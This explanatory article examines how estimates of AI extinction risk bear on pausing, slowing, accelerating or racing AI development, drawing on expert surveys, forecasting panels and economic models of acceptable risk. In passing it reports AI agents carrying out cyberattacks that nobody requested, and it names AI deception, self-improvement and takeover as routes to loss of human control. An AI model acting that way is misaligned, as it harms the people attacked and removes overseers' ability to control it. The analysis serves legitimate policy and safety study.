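# Pause or race: how estimates of AI extinction risk change the case for slowing or accelerating development

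## The choice between pausing, accelerating and racing

Companies and governments that work on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide how fast to go. They can halt, slow down, speed up for the benefits, or try to get ahead of a rival. The decision is grave because many researchers expect AI systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work, and some think such systems could escape human control and kill everyone. An *extinction risk estimate*, often written p(doom), is a stated probability that advanced AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe.

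Suppose two officials, Ward and Lund, advise the same government. They agree about what AI could do for medicine and the economy, what a rival country is planning, and how bad extinction would be. They disagree only about the chance of extinction if their country keeps building AI at its present speed, which Ward puts at 2% and Lund at 40%. Ward may well recommend going ahead and Lund may well recommend stopping, without either making a mistake, because benefits that justify a 2% risk of extinction may not justify a 40% risk.

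Under other assumptions, the two would give the same advice. If the benefits are modest, even a 2% risk is far too high and both should stop. If a rival will build the same system with the same flaws whatever their own country does, stopping would not remove Lund's 40% risk, and Lund may prefer to stay in the race. And if two years of safety work would cut the risk from 40% to 5%, Lund has a reason to wait two years rather than give up the technology.

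### Four courses of action

*Superintelligence* means an AI system that far exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) define it in nearly the same words in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a game-theoretic preprint on whether states could rationally agree to stop, and note that researchers have not settled on a definition. *Loss of control* means that AI systems act outside human direction and nobody can bring them back under it. Roussel and colleagues list abilities that could lead to this, such as deceiving people or self-improvement without human help. A permanent loss of control counts towards p(doom) even if it kills nobody.

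A *pause* is a deliberate halt to developing or deploying more capable systems. It can last for a fixed time, like the six months proposed in a 2023 open letter, or until developers meet a condition, like the scientific consensus on safety set in a 2025 statement on superintelligence. A *slowdown* is deliberately slower development. *Acceleration* is deliberately faster development for its benefits, whether or not a rival exists. A *race* is faster development to be first, with some loss of safety.

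A pause and a slowdown affect different dangers. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of a regulated AI laboratory, borrows a distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *State hazard* comes from having a model of a given capability in the world, and it accumulates each month. *Step hazard* comes from training a stronger model with unknown properties, and it depends on how far capability advances, regardless of how long that takes. A pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues. A slowdown spreads the same steps over more months, so step hazard stays the same and state hazard grows. At a constant state hazard of 1% a month, one extra year carries about an 11% chance of catastrophe (1 − e^−0.12). On this accounting, delay alone makes things slightly worse, so any gain has to come from safety research during the delay, which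 makes every later model less dangerous.

People use the labels loosely. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that his company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's other research continued. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) called this a pause, though Amodei said "delayed". By the definitions above, it was a very small slowdown. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, and thought that figure slightly too low.

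### Why acceleration is not racing

Acceleration and racing both mean developing AI faster, but for different reasons. If every rival stopped tomorrow, the case for racing would disappear, while the case for acceleration would be as strong as before because patients would still be waiting for treatments.

Different evidence therefore counts against accelerating and racing. Someone who wants to accelerate has to show that delay does a lot of harm, and a critic can reply that the benefits will still be there in five years. Someone who wants to race has to show that coming second is much worse than coming first, and that the rival is really trying to build superintelligence. A critic of racing can accept all the hoped-for medical benefits and still object that coming first brings little benefit over coming second, or that a catastrophe would strike the winner too. Conversely, an official could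 consistently expect little good from superintelligence and want nobody to build it, but favour a race if the alternative is a hostile government building it alone.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026 by the company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, separates accelerating from racing. They call it imperative to continue building smarter AI, for science, medicine and security, but they reject a race that one company wins outright. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that he loves "technological acceleration" but loves people more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, combines the cases for accelerating and racing in one sentence. He calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" partly because of rivals, since authoritarian states must not build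 AI first, but also because AI has great benefits and he thinks developers can build it safely.

Even a government that cares a great deal about being first can slow the other side down instead of speeding up. Amodei wants American companies to slow their progress while the United States keeps its export controls on China.

### The four quantities

Most of the disagreement about speed concerns four quantities. The first is the *risk on each course*, written *q* with the course in parentheses, as in *q*(race). Amodei objects to picturing AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, and argues that the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. He is right at least that a single p(doom) leaves out the comparison between courses that a decision-maker needs. Roussel and colleagues set *q*(race) at 15% and treat a full pause as maximum safety,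 with no such risk. That understates the risk of pausing, since Gan's state hazard would continue during a pause. Gan's scenario has a 75% risk at full speed, against 8% for a laboratory that concentrates on safety research first and follows the same development path later. Both figures are based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, not on measurement, and the 8% also depends on how well the research works.

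The *value of success*, *V*, is how good controlled superintelligence would be, on a scale where catastrophe is worth 0 and the world as it is, continuing without superintelligence, is worth 1. *V* = 1.25 means that success would make the world a quarter better than it is.

*Leadership value*, *L*, is how much better off an actor is if it builds controlled superintelligence first than if its rival does. If the rival succeeds, the actor gets *V* − *L*. With *V* = 1.25 and *L* = 0.1, the rival's success is worth 1.15 to the actor, which is still better than today. With *L* = 0.5, it is worth 0.75, and the actor would prefer that nobody had built superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues call the same idea the winner's advantage and vary it from 0, where it makes no difference who wins, to 1, where the winner takes everything.

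People disagree about how long the first laboratory with a fully self-improving model would stay ahead. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, an opinion column, says many in the industry believe the lead would be permanent. The columnist expects it to last a month or two before others catch up or overtake, and points out that the lead among AI models already changes hands regularly. Those changes happened when no laboratory had a fully self-improving model, so they are weak evidence about what would happen once one did.

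The *rate of safety progress*, *k*, is the proportion by which the risk of launching falls per year of further work. If *k* is 0.2, a launch risk of 40% falls to 32% after one year and to 25.6% after two. (In continuous-time models, the risk after *t* years is *q*e^−*kt*, which gives nearly the same figures when *k* is small.) This is probably the least understood of the four quantities. Gan remarks that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's belief that even an extra year or two spent on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk, which implies that *k* is high.

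### Expected value and the risk threshold

The *expected value* of a course of action is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose that Ward and Lund's government can either build superintelligence now or never build it, and has no rival. Building gives *V* with probability 1 − *q* and 0 with probability *q*, so its expected value is (1 − *q*)*V*. Not building gives 1. The two are equal when *q* = 1 − 1/*V*. This probability is the *risk threshold*, and the government does better to build only when *q* is below it.

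| Value of success, *V* | Risk threshold | Ward (2%) | Lund (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | about 1% | do not build | do not build |
| 1.25 | 20% | build | do not build |
| 2 | 50% | build | build |

The two officials' estimates are twenty times apart in every row, but their advice differs only in the middle one.

With *V* = 1.25, Lund's risk estimate of 40% has to fall below 20% before building is better than never building. That takes a little over three years at *k* = 0.2 and more than thirteen at *k* = 0.05. A colleague who shared Lund's estimate but had more faith in safety research would recommend a short pause where Lund might recommend something close to a ban.

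### Who is choosing

The example has one government and no rival. Real decision-makers control less than that, and how much they control affects what they should do.

A company can pause only its own development. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that stops for half a year may do little more than change which firm reaches a given capability first. If its pause lowered the risk of extinction from 40% to 39%, the company would bear nearly all the losses, while nearly all the benefit would go to other people. OpenAI, for example, paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, at what it called "a real competitive cost", and says it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Amodei thinks a company's example matters more than this suggests, because competitors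 copy safety practices that attract recruits and customers. But he concedes that the example works best when the company is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

A government can bind every company on its territory, so that none loses ground to a domestic competitor by being careful, but it cannot bind a foreign rival. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. The AI Futures Project, whose figures Gan uses, puts the leading country's lead at four to eight months and estimates that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading frontier halted. Gan therefore permits 12 months of delay. Development takes 18 months at full speed in the scenario, so the deadline is 30 months. To keep the monthly risk under a cap of about 1%, the laboratory needs at least 17.2 months of safety research, even with all its computing power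 on the task. If the research proves less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the cap and the deadline, so a government acting alone may want to wait longer than its rival's progress allows.

Two governments together can remove the deadline if each can check what the other is doing. If neither builds, neither needs a lead, so leadership value no longer affects the decision. The problem is then close to the one in the table, with *k* added. So an adviser using the same estimate of the danger could tell a company to keep going, a government to slow down and a pair of governments to stop.

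### From the 2023 letter to December 2026

The public argument over speed took shape in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published a letter asking for a six-month pause. Roussel and colleagues count more than 30,000 signatories. Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and in October 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The companies' own calls to slow down came in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that not building AI forgoes its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, that building it too fast is reckless, and that the pace must now come down. His two reasons for slowing were that AI systems had begun to help build their successors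 and that a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. According to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), he still thought the 2023 letter was premature because the models of that time could not act as coherent agents. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the new call, according to *‘We must slow the pace’* (Financial Express, 2026).

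At the start of December 2026, the companies were asking for a slowdown, while the American government still wanted to race. Amodei's second essay, of 30 November, proposed legislation to pace development. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported the company's six-week delay alongside an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. On the same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI was at a "tipping point" and that he would seek a G20 agreement on it in 2027. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasted him with President Donald Trump, who has made winning the AI race against China a national priority. The American government had agreed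 to an incident hotline with China in September, but it also planned to press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*.

Lifland, writing on 1 December, wanted more than any of them. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, try hard for a deal with China, and resume only if the deal failed, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing. He and Amodei both take loss of control seriously and think the American lead is short. But Lifland reads Amodei as hoping to make the risk very small through a domestic slowdown, while Lifland expects making it that small to take many years, longer than any lead the United States has.

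## What estimates of extinction risk measure

Ward and Lund are fictional, but many AI researchers hold views like theirs. In the most recent large survey, a quarter of respondents put the probability of extinction or a comparable disaster at 1% or less, and another quarter at 25% or more. The many estimates from surveys, forecasting panels and interviews differ in what counts as a disaster and how soon it has to happen, and very few come with a stated course of action.

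### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known survey four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of five leading conferences or in one leading journal, and about 10% replied. After the group removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained.

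AI Impacts asked how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%. This question and two variants of it received 1,489 answers in total, of which 51% were at least 10% and 26% were at least 25%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%, with some answers as high as 100%, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

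The previous round surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues analysed the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in a journal in 2025. Each participant answered one of three questions. The first asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second asked for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes the same outcome. The third repeated the first and added "within the next 100 years".

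The median was 5% for the first and third questions, and the means were 16.2% and 14.4%. The median was 10% for the question about losing control of AI, even though that is only one of the ways AI advances could end in extinction or disempowerment. Perhaps people find a disaster more likely when a question specifies a cause. Depending on the question, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave the outcome they were asked about at least a 10% chance. On a separate question about how good or bad advanced AI would be overall, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction.

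News reports often confused these figures. The news site IFLScience called the 5% a mean, although the mean was about three times as high because a few very high answers can raise a mean without affecting the median. The median's doubling from 5% to 10% between the two rounds also overstates the change in opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next, and the mean rose by only about two points.

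Critics have questioned who answers such surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey may have leaned towards an alarmist view. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people had underrated the method because they misunderstood it. Still, with a 10% response rate, worried researchers may have been more likely to answer than others. The survey also probably reached too few people at the leading AI companies, as AI Impacts acknowledges, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences used to find participants. And skill in building AI may not help much in predicting its consequences. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many of them had encountered few of the central ideas of AI safety.

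The AI Impacts respondents also disagreed about speed. When AI Impacts asked them in 2024 which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Just over half had given a disaster at least a 10% chance, so some of those respondents must have chosen the current pace or a faster one.

### Forecasting panels

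The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly questions a panel of AI experts alongside superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a round held in May and June 2026. The institute asked about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. That would be over 800 million deaths. Forecasters considered two scenarios. If progress is slow, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. If it is rapid, AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities:

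| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In an earlier forecasting tournament, the institute asked about extinction itself. Experts put the probability of AI-caused extinction at 3% and superforecasters put it at 0.4%, according to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, an online explainer. The same experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 12%, four times their figure for extinction.

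Probability estimates are much higher when the threshold for catastrophe is lower. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts judged that, under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years.

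### What individuals have said

In September 2026, estimates of extinction risk from people inside the AI companies became front-page news. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining, the first stage of training a model, at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the developers of AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity by the end of 2030, but he gave no probability. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes most of his statement, including his view that Anthropic understands the stakes but is "locked in a race to get there first" because it trusts nobody else to act responsibly. He was optimistic that companies and governments could coordinate, but thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI models.

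Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, answered the next day that Coxon was right about the danger. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. In a later post, he wrote that he considered the risk from present models low. He worried about superintelligence arising when AI systems improve their own successors.

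Others gave higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk at about 50%, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with Irving and eleven other current and former employees of AI companies the same month. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, adds that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. Palisade admits that its sample is not representative, because it approached people through its own contacts and those with something to say were most likely to agree.

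The best-known figures have given the most widely differing estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early writer on the danger, at above 95%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, thinks the probability is effectively zero. The *List of p(doom) values* from PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, notes that he considers it less likely than an asteroid. The list ranks public figures from the highest estimate to the lowest and includes familiar dangers in the ranking. Amodei is just above one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, about 17%, and Musk is a little below it. Neither entry specifies the date or kind of disaster.

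Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google to speak freely about AI, often appears in lists of extinction risk estimates at 50%. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) also gives this number, and its footnote quotes the exchange behind it. An interviewer asked Hinton whether he was as optimistic as he was concerned that humanity could find a good way forward, and he said, "I'm kind of 50-50 on that." Failing to find a good way forward could mean many things short of extinction. PauseAI also notes that Hinton had earlier mentioned 10%.

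| Person | Estimate | Of what | By when | On what course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills all humans | within ten years | not stated |
| Williams | 70% | extinction | within three years | no regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Irving | about 50% | extinction | not stated | not stated |
| Hinton | "50-50" | a good way forward for humanity | not stated | not stated |

### Different outcomes, dates and questions

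Some people who give these estimates mean extinction literally. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Scripps News that he means "the last human drawing the last breath" (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*). That would be hard to bring about because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, people live in many places and depend on infrastructure to different degrees. Even if an AI-driven disaster destroyed the world's institutions, something else would still have to kill the survivors.

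One person can hold several estimates without contradiction. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave a 20% chance that most people die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI and a 22% chance of an AI takeover. He also gave roughly even odds that humanity irreversibly spoils its future within the same ten years. If a list gives only 50% for Christiano, that figure is for the broadest of the three outcomes.

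The choice between pausing and building depends on the broad outcome, because p(doom) includes a permanent loss of control that kills nobody. The AI Impacts question is therefore closer to *q* than a question about literal extinction, which leaves out disempowerment. The institute's 10% death threshold does not match *q*, because it includes disasters from which humanity would recover and excludes a takeover that kills few people.

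The estimates depend just as much on the date. Assuming rapid progress, the institute's median expert gave the same event a 1% chance by 2030 and a 10% chance by 2100. Reports often change the date by accident. A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "this decade", although the article itself has the correct wording. This shortens the period from ten years to just over four. If the risk were the same every year, Hubinger's 10% would mean about 1% a year over ten years, but about 2.4% a year over the shorter period.

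Small changes in a question can also produce large changes in the answer. In its 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2042. When the question was when machines could take over every occupation, the year was 2098. AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also describes, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open question. Someone can, without contradiction, give extinction a 10% chance and still spend more time worrying about misinformation.

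### The risk on each course

Even if everyone agreed on the outcome, the date and the wording, most of these figures would still average over different courses of action. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk of catastrophe is 35% if there is a race and 5% if there is a slowdown, and that the two are equally likely. Her p(doom) is the average of the two risks, weighted by how likely each course is:

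0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 5% = 20%

A second forecaster, who thinks the risk is 20% whatever anyone does, reports the same number. A slowdown removes 30 percentage points of risk by the first forecaster's estimates but none by the second's, so on the second's estimates any drawback of delay is a reason to go ahead. The reported figure is an *unconditional* probability, while the choice depends on the *conditional* ones, *q*(race) and *q*(slowdown).

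The average can mislead even a government that trusts the forecaster completely. With *V* = 1.25, the risk threshold is 20%, which is exactly her headline figure, so building looks neither better nor worse than not building. But her estimates for the two scenarios give a race an expected value of 0.81 and a slowdown an expected value of 1.19, if delay does no harm, compared with 1 for not building.

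A forecaster's overall p(doom) also changes with political news. If the forecaster comes to think that a slowdown has an 80% chance, her p(doom) falls to 11%, even though her estimate of the risk from a race is unchanged. Her 11% can't prove that a slowdown is unnecessary, because it is low only because she expects one. A reader commenting on Hanania's article similarly objects that some optimistic forecasters surely assume governments will ban or curb the technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's results support this. Some of its forecasters expected early disasters to bring protective rules before an AI catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

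PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, unusually explains the basis for his optimism. A note beside his entry says that "the remaining 60%" consists largely of "we can pause", which puts his p(doom) at 40%. If "largely" means more than half, then more than 30 of those 60 points come from futures with a pause. If we also assume that a pause always prevents catastrophe, the whole 40% falls in futures without one, which have a combined probability of less than 70%. His risk without a pause is therefore above 57% (40 divided by 70), and it would be 80% if he gave a pause even odds. Because the 40% combines futures with and without a pause, it understates both the risk he sees in continuing and how much he expects a pause to reduce that risk.

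Williams's 70% is conditional on one course of development, and without his estimate for a regulated or slower course, nobody can tell how much he thinks a slowdown would help. The Forecasting Research Institute gives two conditional figures for risk by 2100, 2% with slower AI progress and 10% with faster progress. The eight-point difference may not all be the benefit of a deliberate slowdown, because the forecasts were conditional on the speed of progress, whatever its cause. Progress might be slow because superintelligence turns out to be very hard to build, and such a world could be safer for reasons that no policy can reproduce. If a government holds back a technology that is easy to build, the danger remains when the restraint ends. The forecasters did agree that fast progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt, so part of the difference probably does measure what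 a slowdown could achieve, but the survey doesn't show how large that part is.

A similar problem arises over whether anybody builds superintelligence. Someone who sees a 10% chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe this century, and a 50% chance that it arrives, thinks the risk is 20% if it does arrive. The 20% figure is the relevant one for a government deciding whether to build it. The 15% that Roussel and colleagues assume for a race is this kind of figure, but they chose it for their model and did not take it from a survey.

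The wording of one survey question came close to specifying a course of action. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll of the audience at a Harvard event. The organisers asked the first AI Impacts question from 2023 with the word "unimpeded" added in parentheses. The audience's mean estimate before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. The added word may explain part of the gap, but most of it could have other causes. People who attend an evening on existential risk are likely to be worried already, the audience chose from ranges whereas the researchers wrote in a number, and AI had progressed for more than two years between the polls. To measure how the course of action affects people's estimates, a survey would have to ask each person for a probability under a race, a slowdown and a pause, with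 the same outcome and date each time.

### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Some critics object to giving any number. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable and that people must be able to "prove or disprove them". A single probability of extinction fails that test. If humanity is still here in 2036, that will not prove Hubinger's "more than 10%" wrong, since his statement allowed for a large chance of survival. The AI Impacts paper itself warns that even experts may be poor judges of a danger with no precedent.

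A related objection goes back to the economist Frank Knight, who separated *risk*, where people know the odds, from *uncertainty*, where they do not. Insurers can estimate the odds of a house fire from records of past fires, but there have been no superintelligences from which to estimate the odds of extinction. On this view, an estimate of 20% is a guess that looks like a measurement, and putting it into an expected-value formula makes it more misleading.

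Defenders of these estimates reply that a government has to choose anyway, and that its choice implies a judgement about the odds. If Ward and Lund's government refuses to estimate the risk, then with *V* = 1.25 it still acts as if the risk were below 20% if it approves superintelligence, or above 20% if it forbids it. Writing the number down at least lets others challenge it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* similarly argues that nobody has access to an objective probability of doom, but that subjective estimates are still useful for setting priorities.

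This reply is incomplete because it assumes that the government maximises expected value. A government might think that the risk is between 1% and 25%, decline to pick a point in that range, and forbid the project because it will not gamble with everyone's lives on unknown odds. We could learn from its decision how it treats uncertainty, but little about where in the range it thinks the risk lies. So the reply shows that policy requires some judgement of likelihood, but not that the judgement has to be a single number.

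Forecasters can also test part of their judgement on nearer, less final events. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050 and the median superforecaster 70%. Both thought it as likely as not to happen by 2035, if it happens. Such forecasts can be checked for calibration while there is still time to learn from them, although a good record on such events would be only weak evidence of skill at predicting extinction.

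For now, it is more honest to give a range than a single figure, and a range is sometimes enough to decide whether to build. If success would make the world only 1% better, the threshold is about 1%, and three quarters of the researchers in the 2024 survey gave answers at or above that. If success would make the world 25% better, the threshold is 20%, which lies between the survey's lower and upper quartiles, so the researchers' disagreement directly affects the decision.

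## How much risk the benefits could justify

Economists and philosophers have tried to derive values of success, such as *V* = 1.25, from how much people consume and how long they live. Their thresholds for acceptable risk range from about 0.001% to 97% for a single decision-maker who has no rival and must build now or never.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines a society that can switch on an advanced AI and run it for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by 10%, about five times the usual American growth rate, and carries a 1% chance of killing everybody. Jones says he made up the 1% figure.

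Whether to run the AI for another year depends on how much people value being alive compared with being richer. Economists put the value of a 40-year-old American's life at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each of roughly 40 remaining years. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. A 1% risk of extinction is therefore as bad as a permanent 6% cut in consumption. Running the AI would permanently raise consumption by 10%, so society should run it.

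As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them and another 10% of consumption matters less. Society should switch the AI off once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. How soon that happens depends on the *curvature* of utility, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones uses a standard utility function:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or *ū* + log *c* when γ = 1

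Here *c* is consumption and γ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures the curvature. Death counts as 0, and Jones chooses the constant *ū* so that a year of life today is worth six years' consumption. The function then gives these values for a year of life:

| Consumption (US average today = 1) | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
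| 10 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 55 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Infinite | infinite | 7 | 6.5 |

With γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), society should stop after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer and the total risk of extinction has reached one in three (1 − e^−0.4). With γ = 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%. With γ = 3, it should stop after less than two and a half years, at a total risk of about 2%.

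Jones's second model fits the choice between building now and never building. All the risk comes at once, when society adopts the AI. If everyone survives, consumption then grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. With γ = 2, a year of life at consumption *c* is worth 7 − 1/*c*. Each future year counts about 2% less than the one before, because people are impatient and some of them die. The sum over all future years is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325 without the AI and 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7 with it. Dividing the second by the first gives *V* = 1.05, so the risk threshold, 1 − 1/*V*, is 4.9%.

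Jones reports the threshold for three values of γ and four versions of success:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer life | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

### Why infinite wealth adds so little

The third column of thresholds covers a *singularity*, in which AI makes consumption infinite at once. With γ = 2, even a singularity justifies a risk of only 7.1%, because utility is bounded. A year of life is worth 6 today and at most 7, however rich people become. Once later years are discounted, ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver half of that gain anyway. A singularity therefore makes the future only about 8% better than ordinary growth would.

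If γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit and infinite consumption is infinitely good. In the model, such consumption is then worth any risk of extinction short of certainty, even 99.9%. Jones finds this unappealing, and it is a good reason not to trust logarithmic utility with stakes this large, because the formula leaves out something people care about.

### Why longer life adds so much

In the longer-life columns, AI also cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, the threshold rises from 4.9% to 29%. It rises this much because each added year of life is worth nearly as much as the last, while added consumption makes each year only slightly better and soon has little further effect. Jones describes lower mortality and extinction risk as being in the same units, since both change the chance of being alive.

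Part of the jump comes from how the model counts people. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so when fewer people die, the population grows faster permanently, and the model counts everyone in it. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) tried other ways of valuing population, assuming AI doubles population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The threshold was 52% if every additional person counted in full, but 8% if additional people counted for less and less. Readers who accept Jones's account of longer life could therefore still disagree about the threshold by a factor of six.

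### Which curvature to believe

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner think γ is probably above 1, as most empirical estimates suggest, and treat 1.5 as a reasonable value. Jones does not report a risk threshold for 1.5, but his formula gives about 10% if AI brings 10% growth and does not lengthen lives. This threshold is almost exactly the median risk estimate in AI Impacts' latest survey, so a small change in γ would reverse the advice.

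Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get far lower thresholds than Jones from a similar model. With growth of 30% a year and a 3% discount rate, they would accept a risk of up to 45% with logarithmic utility, 0.28% with γ = 1.5 and about 0.001% with γ = 2. The difference comes mostly from their assumption that life at a subsistence minimum is worth nothing. Their figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, so with γ = 2 a year of life would be worth some 47,000 years' consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Nobody behaves as if life were worth that much. Jones's 4.9% for the same γ is more believable because he fits his model to the value people seem to place on their lives.

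Both models share a weakness that Growiec and Prettner acknowledge. Economists estimate γ largely from how people spread their spending over time, but a preference for steady income doesn't imply any particular attitude to human extinction.

Jones's model also implies that rich and poor people should make different choices. If running the AI carried a 2% risk a year instead of 1%, the average American would find that risk as bad as a 12% cut in consumption. That is more than the AI offers, so they should want it off. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half as much values a year of life at only 2.5 times their own annual consumption. For them, the same risk is as bad as a 5% cut, so they should want the AI on. A single risk threshold for society therefore hides a conflict between richer people and poorer people, who have less to lose and more to gain.

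Jones leaves safety research out of this model. He considers how much to spend on it in a later paper, which he lists in the slides for *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025).

### Forty years against 1,400

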